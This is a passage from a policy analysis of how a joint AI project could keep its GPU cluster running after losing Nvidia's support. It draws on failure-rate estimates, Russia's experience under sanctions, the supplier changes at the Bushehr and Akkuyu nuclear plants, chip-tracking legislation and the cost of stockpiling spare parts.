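The project could fix flaws in some layers of the software but not others. In September 2024, Nvidia repaired a critical flaw in its Container Toolkit, which lets programs in isolated containers use the GPU. An attacker could use the flaw to break out of a container and take over the server. The toolkit is open source, so a competent outside team could have fixed the flaw. Nvidia also made part of its Linux driver open source in 2022. But the project could not fix a flaw in the signed firmware, even if it found one.

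The usual response is to isolate the cluster. A training cluster can run with very little internet access, but one that serves a model to hospitals and ministries in six countries has to accept requests from outside. The members might therefore have to restrict use of their model long before they ran short of chips.

The software would also fall behind. According to its documentation, Nvidia supports an ordinary production version of its data-center driver for one year and a long-term version for three. Developers of AI software gradually stop testing new releases with old drivers. The project's engineers would have to adapt each new technique to an aging system. They could do this, but it would take time away from the research. By the third year, support for even the long-term driver would have ended, and the project could not lawfully obtain a successor.

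### How many chips are left after three years?

A simple formula gives the number of chips still working when nobody can replace the broken ones:

N(t) = N0·e^(−λt)

N0 is the number of chips at the cut-off, t is the time in years, and λ (lambda) is the yearly failure rate. The formula assumes that every surviving chip is equally likely to fail at any moment. The annual loss shrinks slightly over time because fewer chips remain.

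The answer depends mostly on λ, the share of chips that fail permanently each year, and the public evidence for it is poor. Meta attributed 148 of its interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults occurred in 54 days, a rate of about 1,490 a year, or 9% of the chips. The rate of permanent failure in that cluster was probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults by resetting the chip or reseating a board. If one fault in three were permanent, λ would be 3%.

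The studies from 2025 and 2026 do not provide a direct replacement for this estimate. Cui's data cover two and a half years on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with three models of Nvidia GPU, but they record errors, and a chip can have many errors and still work. The data are more useful for showing where errors occur. The most vulnerable hardware component was the GPU System Processor, a small processor that helps manage the chip and runs Nvidia's signed firmware. A restart may clear an error there, but if the cause is a firmware bug, the error will keep coming back until Nvidia fixes the bug.

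Newer chips can be less reliable than older ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100. It also cites a report of a 3,000-GPU cluster that went 56.6 hours between failures at best. At that rate, the cluster would have about 155 failures a year, enough to lose about 5% of its chips if each failure destroyed one.

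IBM's experience was much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running through hardware faults, cites IBM's failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and adds that many of the failures needed vendor repair. Without repairs, those rates would equal a λ of roughly 24% to 60% a year.

| Assumption | λ per year | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three of Meta's chip faults is permanent | 3% | 97,000 | 91,000 |
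| Every failure in the 3,000-GPU cluster destroys a chip | 5% | 95,000 | 86,000 |
| Every one of Meta's chip faults is permanent | 9% | 91,000 | 76,000 |
| IBM's lower rate, with no repairs | 24% | 79,000 | 49,000 |
| IBM's higher rate, with no repairs | 60% | 55,000 | 17,000 |

The last two rows are too pessimistic for a competent operator. A server with one dead part still contains many good ones, and technicians can build one working machine from two broken ones. If IBM's rates count servers with eight GPUs each, and each failure destroys one GPU, the yearly loss is 3% to 7.5% of the chips, close to the estimates from Meta's data. The rows do show how much depends on having people who can do this work, since the same hardware could lose a tenth of its chips in three years with them or more than half without them.

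A constant λ probably understates failures in the third year, because fans, solder joints and cooling systems wear out with age. Nvidia's recent racks also connect 72 GPUs as one unit, so a leak or a failed connection can affect far more GPUs than in an eight-GPU server. Operators can slow the wear by running the chips cooler and below full power, but this reduces output.

A cut-off of new chips does more harm than the failure of old ones. Under the cost projection by Abecassis and colleagues, a project that had matched the leaders would have about 28% of their hardware after two years without deliveries, and failures at 9% a year would lower that only to 23%. The project would therefore fall behind the frontier while most of its cluster still worked. It could still run its existing models. This is easier to sustain than training because running one model usually takes far fewer chips at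 once, and a broken server need not stop the others.

### Nvidia's departure from Russia

Russia is a real example of a country losing vendor support. Nvidia suspended shipments there in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and closed its Russian office that October. In the same month, Russian users reported that Nvidia's website was blocking their driver downloads. The drivers they had already installed kept working.

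When Nvidia left Russia, the internet company Yandex had three AI supercomputers with nearly 3,800 A100 chips between them. The largest had ranked 19th in the world in November 2021. All three kept running. Sber, a state-controlled bank that also had large Nvidia clusters, released its chatbot GigaChat in April 2023, and Yandex announced YandexGPT a month later. Both companies later trained newer versions.

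This is good evidence that a cluster can keep running for more than a year after its maker's support ends. It does not help to estimate λ, because neither company has published its failure records. The cut-off was also incomplete. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia more than a thousand advanced Dell servers designed for AI chips from Nvidia or AMD. Finland and Japan could hardly supply a public research laboratory that way, so a joint project might do worse than Russia did.

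Russian companies suffered more from being unable to expand their clusters than from breakdowns. A cluster of a few thousand A100s was respectable in 2021. Within three years, American companies were training on tens of thousands of newer chips, and the Russian machines, though still working, had fallen far down the world rankings.

### Russia's airliners

Russia's airlines are a longer and better documented case of the same problem. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them with parts, maintenance and technical advice at the start of March 2022. The airlines depended on Western jets for most of their traffic. More than 400 of those jets belonged to foreign leasing companies, and the airlines kept most of them.

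Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 105 million in 2023, according to official figures, and about 112 million in 2024, although many people had expected the fleet to shrink quickly. Part of the drop in 2022 came from closed foreign airspace and closed airports in southern Russia, so the drop overstates the effect of missing parts.

The airlines managed this partly by dismantling some aircraft for parts. In June 2022 the government advised them to strip some jets so that the rest could fly until at least 2025. Two months later, Reuters found that Aeroflot was dismantling several, including an almost new Airbus A350. Airlines also bought parts abroad. Reuters traced at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts that reached Russia between May 2022 and June 2023, mostly through intermediaries in other countries.

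The newest aircraft had the most trouble. By October 2024, Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 jets from the Airbus A320neo family. Many of these had Pratt & Whitney engines with a manufacturing defect that grounded aircraft worldwide, but Russian airlines, unlike others, could not send the engines to an authorized workshop. A joint project might have the same problem with its latest accelerators, because few spare parts exist for them and few people outside the manufacturer know how to repair them.

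Safety declined less visibly. JACDEC, a German company that tracks air accidents, counted about twice as many incidents in Russia in 2023 as in 2022, though this is a rough measure because it depends on what the press reports and how closely people watch. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines A320 landed in a Siberian wheat field after a hydraulic failure, and everyone survived. No Boeing or Airbus flown by a Russian airline had a fatal crash in the first three years, although older Soviet designs and a Russian-built Superjet did.

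An airline that cannot certify an aircraft must ground it or accept more risk to passengers. Russia accepted the risk and relaxed some of its maintenance rules. A failed accelerator endangers nobody directly, so a cluster can run closer to breakdown. The nearest equivalent to air safety is security, because a cluster with unpatched flaws can perform normally for years until somebody exploits one. Governments that had put their most sensitive models on such a cluster would face a choice much like Russia's: they could stop using it or accept a greater risk of attack.

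### Chips that would need renewed permission

A cut-off cluster declines slowly because its chips work without anybody's continuing approval. Some researchers have proposed chips that would need it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (RAND Corporation, 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip would need a digitally signed license that covers a limited amount of use. Once the license was used up, the owner would have to obtain another.

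With λ at 9%, an ordinary cluster takes almost eight years to lose half its chips. But if every chip needed a new license every 90 days, the whole cluster would stop within 90 days of a refusal, however many spare parts the project had stored. The supplying member would gain control that it lacks today over machines it had already sold. Britain depends on the United States to maintain its Trident missiles, but that dependence is milder because the missiles do not need new American permission every quarter.

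Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a related device, a secure processor beside the AI chip. It could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Controlling those connections would be enough to prevent large-scale training, which depends on them. They estimate that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. They propose the device as a way for rival states to check each other's compliance with an agreement. A joint project could want it for the same purpose, but its members would need to agree on who holds the keys.

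A location check is much less intrusive because it reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about its work. The chip, or software on its server, exchanges signals with computers at known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could do the same job now by visiting data centers and counting chips, while dependable checks built into the chip need better hardware security first. Belfield would add on-chip features to the "Secure Chips Agreement" only after a chip registry and random audits.

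Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not done so by December 4.

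The Chip Security Act would require less than its supporters' speeches suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism for verifying whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would meet that requirement. The strictest option in the draft would make a GPU signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Neither option requires a switch that turns the chip off. But the requirement would apply to chips in any foreign country, so it would cover a cluster in France as well as one in Malaysia.

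Another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, so the United States would control maintenance that a Dutch company performs on its own products. The bill targets China, but the same method could be used against a project that relies on European or Japanese engineers to keep it independent.

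Nvidia has moved toward the location checks while rejecting remote shutdown. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had stated in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

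On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

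A joint project that owns its cluster and keeps it for its own members is not a neocloud, but the requirement could affect it if it rented machines from one, as Abecassis and colleagues expect at the start, or sold spare capacity to companies. Nvidia announced the requirement a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress about smuggled chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The company may therefore widen it if lawmakers remain dissatisfied.

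Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence as a service, so a halt to services would take away a dependent project's means of proving where its chips are. As far as Nvidia has disclosed, the tool cannot stop a chip from computing, but officials could treat the missing reports as a sign of smuggling and a reason to keep the cut-off in place. The members could guard against this by agreeing in advance to let inspectors visit the cluster and count the chips, which requires no cooperation from Nvidia.

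## How was the supplier replaced at the Bushehr and Akkuyu nuclear plants?

A project that permanently loses its chip supplier can keep using its old cluster until it wears out or find another supplier. Two nuclear power plants show what changing suppliers involves. At Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, a German company left two unfinished reactors in 1979, and Russia completed one of them in 2011 to its own design. At Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, Russia's state nuclear corporation Rosatom is building the plant, but a German maker of electrical equipment failed to deliver. Chinese companies provided substitutes, and Turkey's energy minister put the delay at almost a year and a half.

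### How the German project ended

The Shah led a delegation to see Soviet reactors at Novovoronezh in 1973, but Iran then chose the German company Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a Siemens subsidiary, because its offer seemed cheaper, according to Rosatom's *Technologies of the East and the West combined at Bushehr NPP* (2015). KWU began work on two reactors of 1,200 to 1,300 megawatts each in 1975.

Before they signed, the two sides worried about fuel supply. Biagosch (1974), in *Memorandum from Biagosch to Klaus Barthelt*, told KWU's chairman that the German research ministry expected Iran to ask for back-up guarantees in case Soviet deliveries of enriched uranium failed. A ministry official thought this would mean opening Germany's own stockpile. India later obtained promises about fuel from the United States for much the same reason. Biagosch did not discuss what Iran would do if KWU itself left.

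Work at Bushehr stopped in January 1979, during the Iranian revolution. The first reactor was 85% to 90% complete and the second about half. KWU withdrew in July, citing about $450 million in unpaid bills.

Sources differ on who ended the project. *Bushehr*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, blames the new Iranian government, which abandoned the plant after Ayatollah Khomeini had declared it "anti-Islamic". But MEES's *Kraftwerke Union Seeks Permission to Finish Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (1991) reported a KWU spokesman as saying that the company had canceled the contract unilaterally after a default. Rosatom also cites a Western embargo on nuclear technology, but this probably came too late to be the cause, since KWU had left months before the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran led to the first US sanctions. The other two accounts are compatible, because Iran stopped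 wanting the plant and paying for it, and KWU then formally left.

The customer was therefore at least as responsible as the supplier for the halt in 1979. The real cut-off came later, when Iran changed its mind and asked the Germans to return. KWU suggested running the plant on natural gas instead, which Iran did not want. In early 1991 KWU formally asked the German government for permission to finish the reactors, but it never resumed work. *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this as a refusal by Siemens under extreme diplomatic pressure from the United States. The 1991 request suggests that the company would have gone back if its government had let it. Although the United States was not a party to the contract, its pressure on an ally was enough to keep a willing supplier away.

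Iraqi aircraft had meanwhile attacked the plant seven times between March 1984 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. The first raid did little harm, but by the end one reactor was severely damaged, and workers had sealed the structure and covered its dome in sheet metal.

Iran also took Siemens to arbitration in Paris. It claimed billions of dollars, arguing that it had paid for an unfinished plant. The dispute was still unresolved in 1998, 19 years after KWU left. By then Iran had hired another builder, so even a full win would have brought it only money.

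### Fitting a Russian reactor into a German building

Russia and Iran signed two agreements on nuclear cooperation in August 1992 and a contract for Bushehr in January 1995. FAS puts the price at at least $780 million and possibly as much as $1 billion. The Russian nuclear industry had few other customers after the Soviet collapse, and Vladimir Pavlov, the executive in charge of the project, told Rosatom's newsletter that the contract helped keep the country's reactor builders in business.

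Iran required the Russians to use the German equipment already at the site. Much of it was practically new, and Iranian staff had stored it carefully. Iran expected reusing it to make the plant cheaper.

The Russians could keep the main buildings and much of the auxiliary machinery. According to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks Bushehr commissioning*, the finished plant contains more than 12,000 tonnes of German equipment. But Russian factories had to make all the main reactor components from scratch.

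A reactor's central parts work only as a set. In a pressurized water reactor, the fuel heats water in a steel vessel. Pumps push this water through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The fuel's shape determines the vessel's internal layout and the position of the control rods, and the heat output determines the size of the pumps and steam generators. KWU's fuel assemblies were square, whereas those of the Russian VVER-1000 are hexagonal, so the Russians could not put their fuel into a German core. Russian steam generators are also horizontal and take up more floor space than upright German ones. FAS noted that the reactor building would need enlarging to hold them.

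Missing documents slowed the rest of the work. Iran had no complete inventory of what KWU had left, so Russian engineers went through the storerooms and unpacked, examined and repacked several thousand items. The designers could not wait for the results, so they drew up plans as if all the plant's equipment would be Russian, then had to revise them each time a German machine arrived from storage. The buildings also differed from the drawings, because KWU's crews had made changes during construction.

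Design codes, the technical rules that a plant and its parts must satisfy, caused a different problem. KWU had followed the German codes of the 1970s, but the Russians had to follow modern Russian ones, so they needed evidence that each German machine met a standard its maker had never considered. For example, the plant's safety depends on diesel generators that supply emergency power if it loses its connection to the grid. The German generators were already in place and in excellent condition, but they had no documentation. In 2000 the Russians rejected them and brought their own.

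The cooling machines almost went unused too. Because Bushehr is hot and humid, the plant needs large refrigeration units, each able to remove 17.4 megawatts of heat. Three of them, made by the Swiss company Sulzer, were in storage, also without documents. The Russians decided not to use them and tried to buy similar machines in South Korea and elsewhere, but every possible seller refused because of the sanctions on Iran. The engineers returned to the Sulzer units and by 2008 had found a way to prove them safe. Good engineers could therefore make up for missing documents, but it took them years to work out how.

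The Russians first sought a turbine from Ukraine. KWU had built the foundation for a turbine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the Ukrainian company Turboatom made one short enough for the building. Ukraine gave up the $45 million sale in March 1998, during a visit by US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. A standard Russian turbine was too long, and altering the foundation to fit it would have wrecked the building. A St. Petersburg factory therefore built a shorter turbine, running at 3,000 revolutions per minute, to fit the German foundation. It ran smoothly from the first start, but no other plant has one.

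Rosatom's newsletter also reports that Iran now accepts that a new plant would have been cheaper and more efficient. Rosatom has an interest in saying this, because it shifts the blame for years of delay onto Iran's condition. But the details of its account support the claim, since nearly every problem it describes came from fitting new equipment to old or from suppliers that stayed away for political reasons.

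### How much of the delay came from the supplier's exit?

The Bushehr reactor joined the grid at the start of September 2011, more than 32 years after work stopped. NTI gives the date as February 2012, but World Nuclear News reported the connection when it happened and gave the initial output as about 60 megawatts.

| Period | Approximate length | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 to September 1980 | 1.7 years | Revolution, cancellation, unpaid bills |
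| September 1980 to August 1988 | 8 years | War with Iraq |
| August 1988 to January 1995 | 6.5 years | No contract with a supplier able to finish the plant |
| January 1995 to 2001 | 6 years | Construction time expected in the Russian contract |
| 2001 to September 2011 | 10 years | Mixed designs, lost suppliers, late work and payments |

The six and a half years without a builder are the delay most clearly caused by losing KWU, though Iran also needed time to recover from the war. It is harder to say how much of the last ten years' delay resulted from KWU's exit. Iranian companies were responsible for part of the work and were behind schedule by March 1998, and the Russians took over the whole job that August. In 2007 Russia withheld the first fuel, citing late payments, which Iran denied. In February 2011, the operators had to unload all the fuel from the core because a broken pump from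 the German project had left metal particles in the cooling system. KWU's exit therefore delayed the plant by at least six years, and perhaps by as many as 16.

A rough comparison with Akkuyu suggests that the work Russia inherited at Bushehr saved little if any time. Rosatom began building Akkuyu's first reactor on an empty site in 2018 and hopes it will produce electricity in early 2027, less than nine years later, despite sanctions and a financing crisis. The Russian phase at Bushehr took more than 16 years, even though the buildings were largely in place at the start. Russia's nuclear industry was much weaker in the 1990s, which explains part of the difference.

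The cost of replacing the supplier is harder to isolate than the delay. Iran had paid KWU for years of construction before it paid Russia, and the price of the Russian contract does not include the electricity Iran went without. The $450 million that KWU claimed was a debt for past work, so it was a cause of KWU's exit and should not count as a replacement cost.

### Iran's dependence on Russia

Iran's German supplier would not return to Bushehr, so Iran replaced it with a Russian one, which it could not easily leave. Russia shipped 82 tons of fuel for the first load between December 2007 and January 2008. Iran must send the spent fuel back to Russia once it is safe to transport, mainly so that nobody can extract plutonium from it for weapons. The American company Westinghouse also makes fuel for Russian reactors of this type, but US sanctions keep it from selling any to Iran. In 2017 Iran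 signed a contract for reserve fuel, again with Russia's Rosatom.

Iran and Russia had planned to share the operation of the Bushehr plant equally for at least a year, but in 2011 they agreed to limit Russia's role to the early stages. Russian specialists nevertheless stayed, and Rosatom began work on two more reactors at the site.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Rosatom evacuated hundreds of its staff, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026). By August, 25 Russian specialists were at Bushehr. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said that a return to prewar conditions depended on a final agreement between Washington and Tehran, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). By mid-November the number of staff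 had risen to 180, and the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported a plan to increase it to 300 in *«Росатом» планирует увеличить число сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» до 300 человек* (2026).

Rosatom left because its staff were in danger, apparently not to put pressure on Iran, but the effect on the customer is similar either way. A plant that needs foreign specialists can lose them for reasons unrelated to the contract. The new reactors are the most exposed. In May 2026 the reactor for the second unit was a little over 60% complete and its steam generators were half complete, and Rosatom planned to start shipping the main equipment in 2027. If Russia withdrew now, Iran would again own buildings designed for a reactor it did not have.

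The first unit seems more secure. Vesti's *АЭС "Бушер" в Иране подключили к электросети после планового ремонта энергоблока* (2026) reported that it returned to the grid on November 28, 2026, after its yearly maintenance and refueling. The next day, Russia's ambassador said it had generated more than 80 billion kilowatt-hours since it opened, according to Haberler's *Buşehr Nükleer Santrali'nde inşaat sürüyor, 300 Rus uzman bekleniyor* (2026). That is about two-thirds of what a 915-megawatt reactor could have produced at full power over the whole period. Replacing the supplier eventually worked, and Iran has had 15 years of useful, if interrupted, service from the reactor.

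### The missing German parts at Akkuyu

Akkuyu will have four Russian VVER-1200 reactors. Rosatom finances, builds, owns and will operate the plant under a 2010 agreement. Turkey provides the site and has promised to buy much of the electricity. *Turkey's nuclear power plant* (2025), from the Polish government-funded research center OSW, estimates the cost at $24 billion to $25 billion.

In 2020 a Russian contractor ordered gas-insulated switchgear for Akkuyu from Siemens Energy, which Siemens had spun off that year. The switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that connect the plant's generators to the high-voltage lines and disconnect them if there is a fault, never arrived. A Siemens Energy spokesman said in DW's *Germany's Siemens Energy in legal spat with Russia's Rosatom* (2025) that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company waited a "long time" for export permits from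 the German authorities.

The German government never publicly refused the permits, but it took so long that Rosatom ordered the equipment from China in 2024. On October 20 of that year, Chancellor Olaf Scholz assured Turkey that the German equipment would come after all. But the Turkish energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, said workers had already demolished the building intended for the Siemens equipment and were putting up a different one for the Chinese equipment, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey to ditch Siemens for China contractor to build nuclear plant* (2024). Siemens Energy had its permits by January 2025, but it no longer had a customer for the equipment.

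For a dependent AI project, this example shows that a slow license can have the same effect as a refusal. It also shows that the supplying government loses most of its influence once the buyer has paid for a substitute and changed the site to fit it, because an offer to resume deliveries is then worth very little.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. In September 2024 Bayraktar expected a delay of a few months (XM, *Turkish nuclear plant delayed by withheld Siemens parts, China to supply*). The following month Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, called the parts significant but "not critical" (Interfax, *Russia, Turkey assessing influence of delays in equipment delivery on Akkuyu NPP*, 2024). Bayraktar later raised his estimate to almost a year and a half (The Caspian Post, *Türkiye Plans to Commission First Reactor of Akkuyu NPP This Year*). In August 2025 Likhachev put the delay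 at only three to four months, though he may have been counting from a later target date (Interfax, *Turkey close to commissioning first Akkuyu NPP reactor next year*, 2025).

Replacing the supplier probably delayed Akkuyu by a year and a half at most. Turkey first planned to start the reactor in 2023, and funding problems explain much of the delay since then. Sanctions made banks reluctant to handle Russian payments, and some of the project's funds were frozen in the United States. *Critical delay hits Russia's building of Turkey's first nuclear plant* (bne IntelliNews, May 2025) reported that about $7 billion had not arrived. Russia provided another $9 billion by the end of the year, according to *Turkey says Russia gave it $9 billion in new financing for Akkuyu* (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Bayraktar also blamed the pandemic and the war, in *Work on first unit of Akkuyu NPP 95% complete* (TASS).

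The later schedule also suggests that the switchgear alone cannot account for the delay. In December 2024 Likhachev told Turkish reporters that Chinese specialists had already installed more than half of the replacement equipment, according to Daily Sabah. But the reactor began its hot tests, which run the systems at working temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel, only in November 2026, nearly two years later. According to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026), the Turkish regulator must inspect the plant after the tests before it decides whether to allow fuel loading. In World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026), Likhachev said he hopes for fuel loading in December and electricity in January or February.

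Even a missing part can still be expensive. If Bayraktar's estimate is right and the reactor would have run at 90% of capacity, the delay prevented it from generating about 14 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $1.75 billion at the price Turkey has agreed to pay for most of the output.

### Replacing a part and replacing a design

Rosatom could replace the German switchgear at Akkuyu because switchgear has a well-defined function. An engineer can specify the voltage, the current and how quickly the breakers must open, and several manufacturers can meet those requirements. The Chinese switchgear needed a different building but not a different reactor, turbine or control system. At Bushehr, the missing supplier had designed the parts that determine the design of most of the others, so replacing those parts affected the building, the fuel, the turbine and the safety documents.

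Akkuyu's turbines fall between these two cases, and the project was lucky with them. *Turkey's Nuclear Turbines*, by the nuclear analyst Hibbs, explains that the plant uses a French design that the American company General Electric owned until May 2024. The first turbine reached the site in 2021, before the invasion. Rosatom and Chinese companies also make turbines, but Hibbs expected changing suppliers to bring significant costs and delays. If Washington had blocked the first turbine in 2020, the project might have had to rebuild Akkuyu's turbine hall as well as its switchgear building.

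China's help also did not change Turkey's main dependence, which is on Russia. Rosatom still supplies the design, the fuel and the operators, and it expects to run the plant for 60 years. The Chinese switchgear allowed the Russian project to continue, but it would be of little use to Turkey if Russia withdrew.

In an AI cluster, power supplies, pumps and optical transceivers resemble the switchgear, because a project can specify what it needs and buy from another company. The accelerators resemble the reactor, because Nvidia designs its chips together with their boards, fast links, firmware and programming libraries, and a rival's chip comes with its own versions of all of these. A project that changed supplier would keep its land, grid connection and much of its cooling system, but it would have to replace the most expensive equipment and move its software to the new chips.

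Russian engineers could not use the German generators because nobody could prove what they were. Data centers also change during construction, so a new supplier would need accurate records of the power, cooling and network connections. A project can demand these records at every stage of construction for very little money, but it may be unable to get them after a quarrel.

American pressure on other countries could be a bigger problem for chips than it was for reactors. Iran lost its Ukrainian turbine and its possible South Korean cooling machines because those countries' governments or companies did not want trouble with Washington. They had a choice, at least formally, whereas a replacement chip supplier that relied on TSMC might need an American license under the foreign direct product rule.

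An AI cluster could change suppliers faster than Bushehr, where Russian construction took 16 years. A cluster can do most of its work with 90% of its chips, whereas a reactor produces nothing if one main component is missing. The project could therefore install the new supplier's chips in stages, beside the old ones, and give each type separate tasks. No safety regulator would have to approve the combination. If another company had enough chips to sell, the physical replacement might take months, though a large data center could need new cooling and power equipment first. Chips also need no fuel from their maker, so the new supplier would have less control over a finished cluster than Russia has over Bushehr.

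The comparison between reactors and AI chips is weakest on obsolescence. A kilowatt-hour from an old reactor is as useful as one from a new reactor, so Turkey could promise to pay a fixed price for Akkuyu's electricity for 15 years, and Iran could put cooling machines from the 1970s into service in 2008. Buyers of computing would be unlikely to sign a contract like Turkey's, because chips improve so quickly. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, and the H100 reached 989 trillion two years later. Nvidia's fastest chip of 2006 performed less than one trillion, at a higher precision, and would be useless in a modern cluster even in perfect condition.

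The same delay does far more damage to an AI project. A year and a half is 2.5% of the 60 years Rosatom intends to run Akkuyu, but 30% of the life of a chip that stays useful for five years. Turkey's reactor will sell the same amount of electricity whether it opens in 2025 or 2027, while an AI project falls behind its competitors as it waits. Under the cost projection of Abecassis and colleagues, 18 months without new chips would leave the project with about 38% of the leaders' hardware.

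Fast obsolescence does make a change of supplier easier to plan. A project has to replace most of its accelerators every few years anyway, and it can choose another company's chips for the next generation without trying to combine them with the old ones. Iran insisted on saving its German equipment because it had cost a great deal and still looked new. An AI project will be similarly tempted to save its old chips if it loses its supplier a year after a large delivery, when those chips are still valuable and the replacements do not work well with them.

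## How long could a stockpile of chips and spare parts last?

A project that fears a cut-off can buy extra hardware while the supplier is still willing to sell. It could store spare parts to keep an existing cluster at full strength as its chips fail, or whole systems, with servers and network equipment, to build another cluster later. Enough spares for three years would cost between an eighth and a third of the cluster's price. A complete second cluster would cost as much as the first and would preserve the project's position for less than a year, because the leading clusters grow so quickly.

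### Spares for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the project owns 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 to $50,000 each, including their servers and network, or $3 billion to $5 billion in total. Two estimates suggest that this price is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware of Colossus, which the American company xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia chips, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, which comes to about $4 billion for 100,000 chips that each use as much electricity as a chip in Colossus.

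If technicians replace every chip that fails, the number of spares they need is

S = λ·N·T

where λ is the yearly failure rate, N the number of chips in service and T the number of years. At a rate of 9%, the higher estimate from Meta's failure records, three years take 27,000 chips. At 3% they take 9,000. The first figure is a little higher than the 24,000 chips that the cluster would lose if nobody replaced them, because a full cluster has more chips that can fail.

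With this many chips, chance has little effect on the three-year total. If chips fail independently at a rate of 9%, the total will almost always be within 500 of 27,000. The main uncertainty is the failure rate itself, λ. A project can estimate λ more accurately by recording its own failures from the first day, and adjust its orders accordingly.

High-bandwidth memory does not need a separate reserve. It sits in the same package as the processor, so when it fails the project usually loses the whole accelerator, and the 9% already includes those failures. Ordinary server parts break less often. During Meta's 54-day training run, power supplies and disks caused three interruptions each, and system memory caused two. At the same rate, power supplies would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 chips about 370 times in three years. More power supplies than that would fail, because backup units keep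 servers running through many of the failures, but replacements are cheap. Allowing 3% of the cluster's price for system memory, disks, power supplies and cooling parts should be generous.

Network parts cost even less. At Alibaba's failure rates, a network with 300,000 links and 5,000 switches would lose about 6,200 links and 92 switches in three years. If every failed link needs a new $1,000 transceiver at each end and a switch costs $40,000, the replacements would cost about $16 million.

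The software archive needs only a few dozen servers, on which technicians can test old versions together. Nvidia's list price for its business software has been $4,500 per GPU per year, so three years of paid subscriptions for the whole cluster would cost $1.35 billion, as much as the most expensive set of spare chips. The table assumes that the project uses free software instead.

| Three-year reserve | 3% failure rate | 9% failure rate |
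|---|---|---|
| Spare accelerators | $270–450 million | $810 million–1.35 billion |
| Memory, disks, power and cooling parts | $90–150 million | $90–150 million |
| Network parts | about $20 million | about $20 million |
| Software archive and test servers | about $10 million | about $10 million |
| Total | $390–630 million | $930 million–1.53 billion |
| Share of the cluster's price | 13% | 31% |

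The allowances for the smaller parts are rough, but even doubling them would change the total by less than switching from one failure rate to the other. The form of the spares matters more, because if the maker mounts two GPUs on one board, a single failure uses up both chips unless the project has people who can salvage the good one.

### Storing the chips or running them

Spare chips provide no computing while they are in storage, so it may be better to install them. If the project put all 127,000 chips into service on the first day and never replaced any, about 97,000 would still work after three years at a 9% annual failure rate, and the average over the period would be 111,000. If it kept 27,000 in storage as replacements, it would have 100,000 working throughout and get about a tenth less computing from the same purchase.

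Running the extra chips also exposes faulty ones early, while the maker still replaces them under warranty. A chip left in its box for two years may turn out to be defective only after the cut-off, when nobody will replace it.

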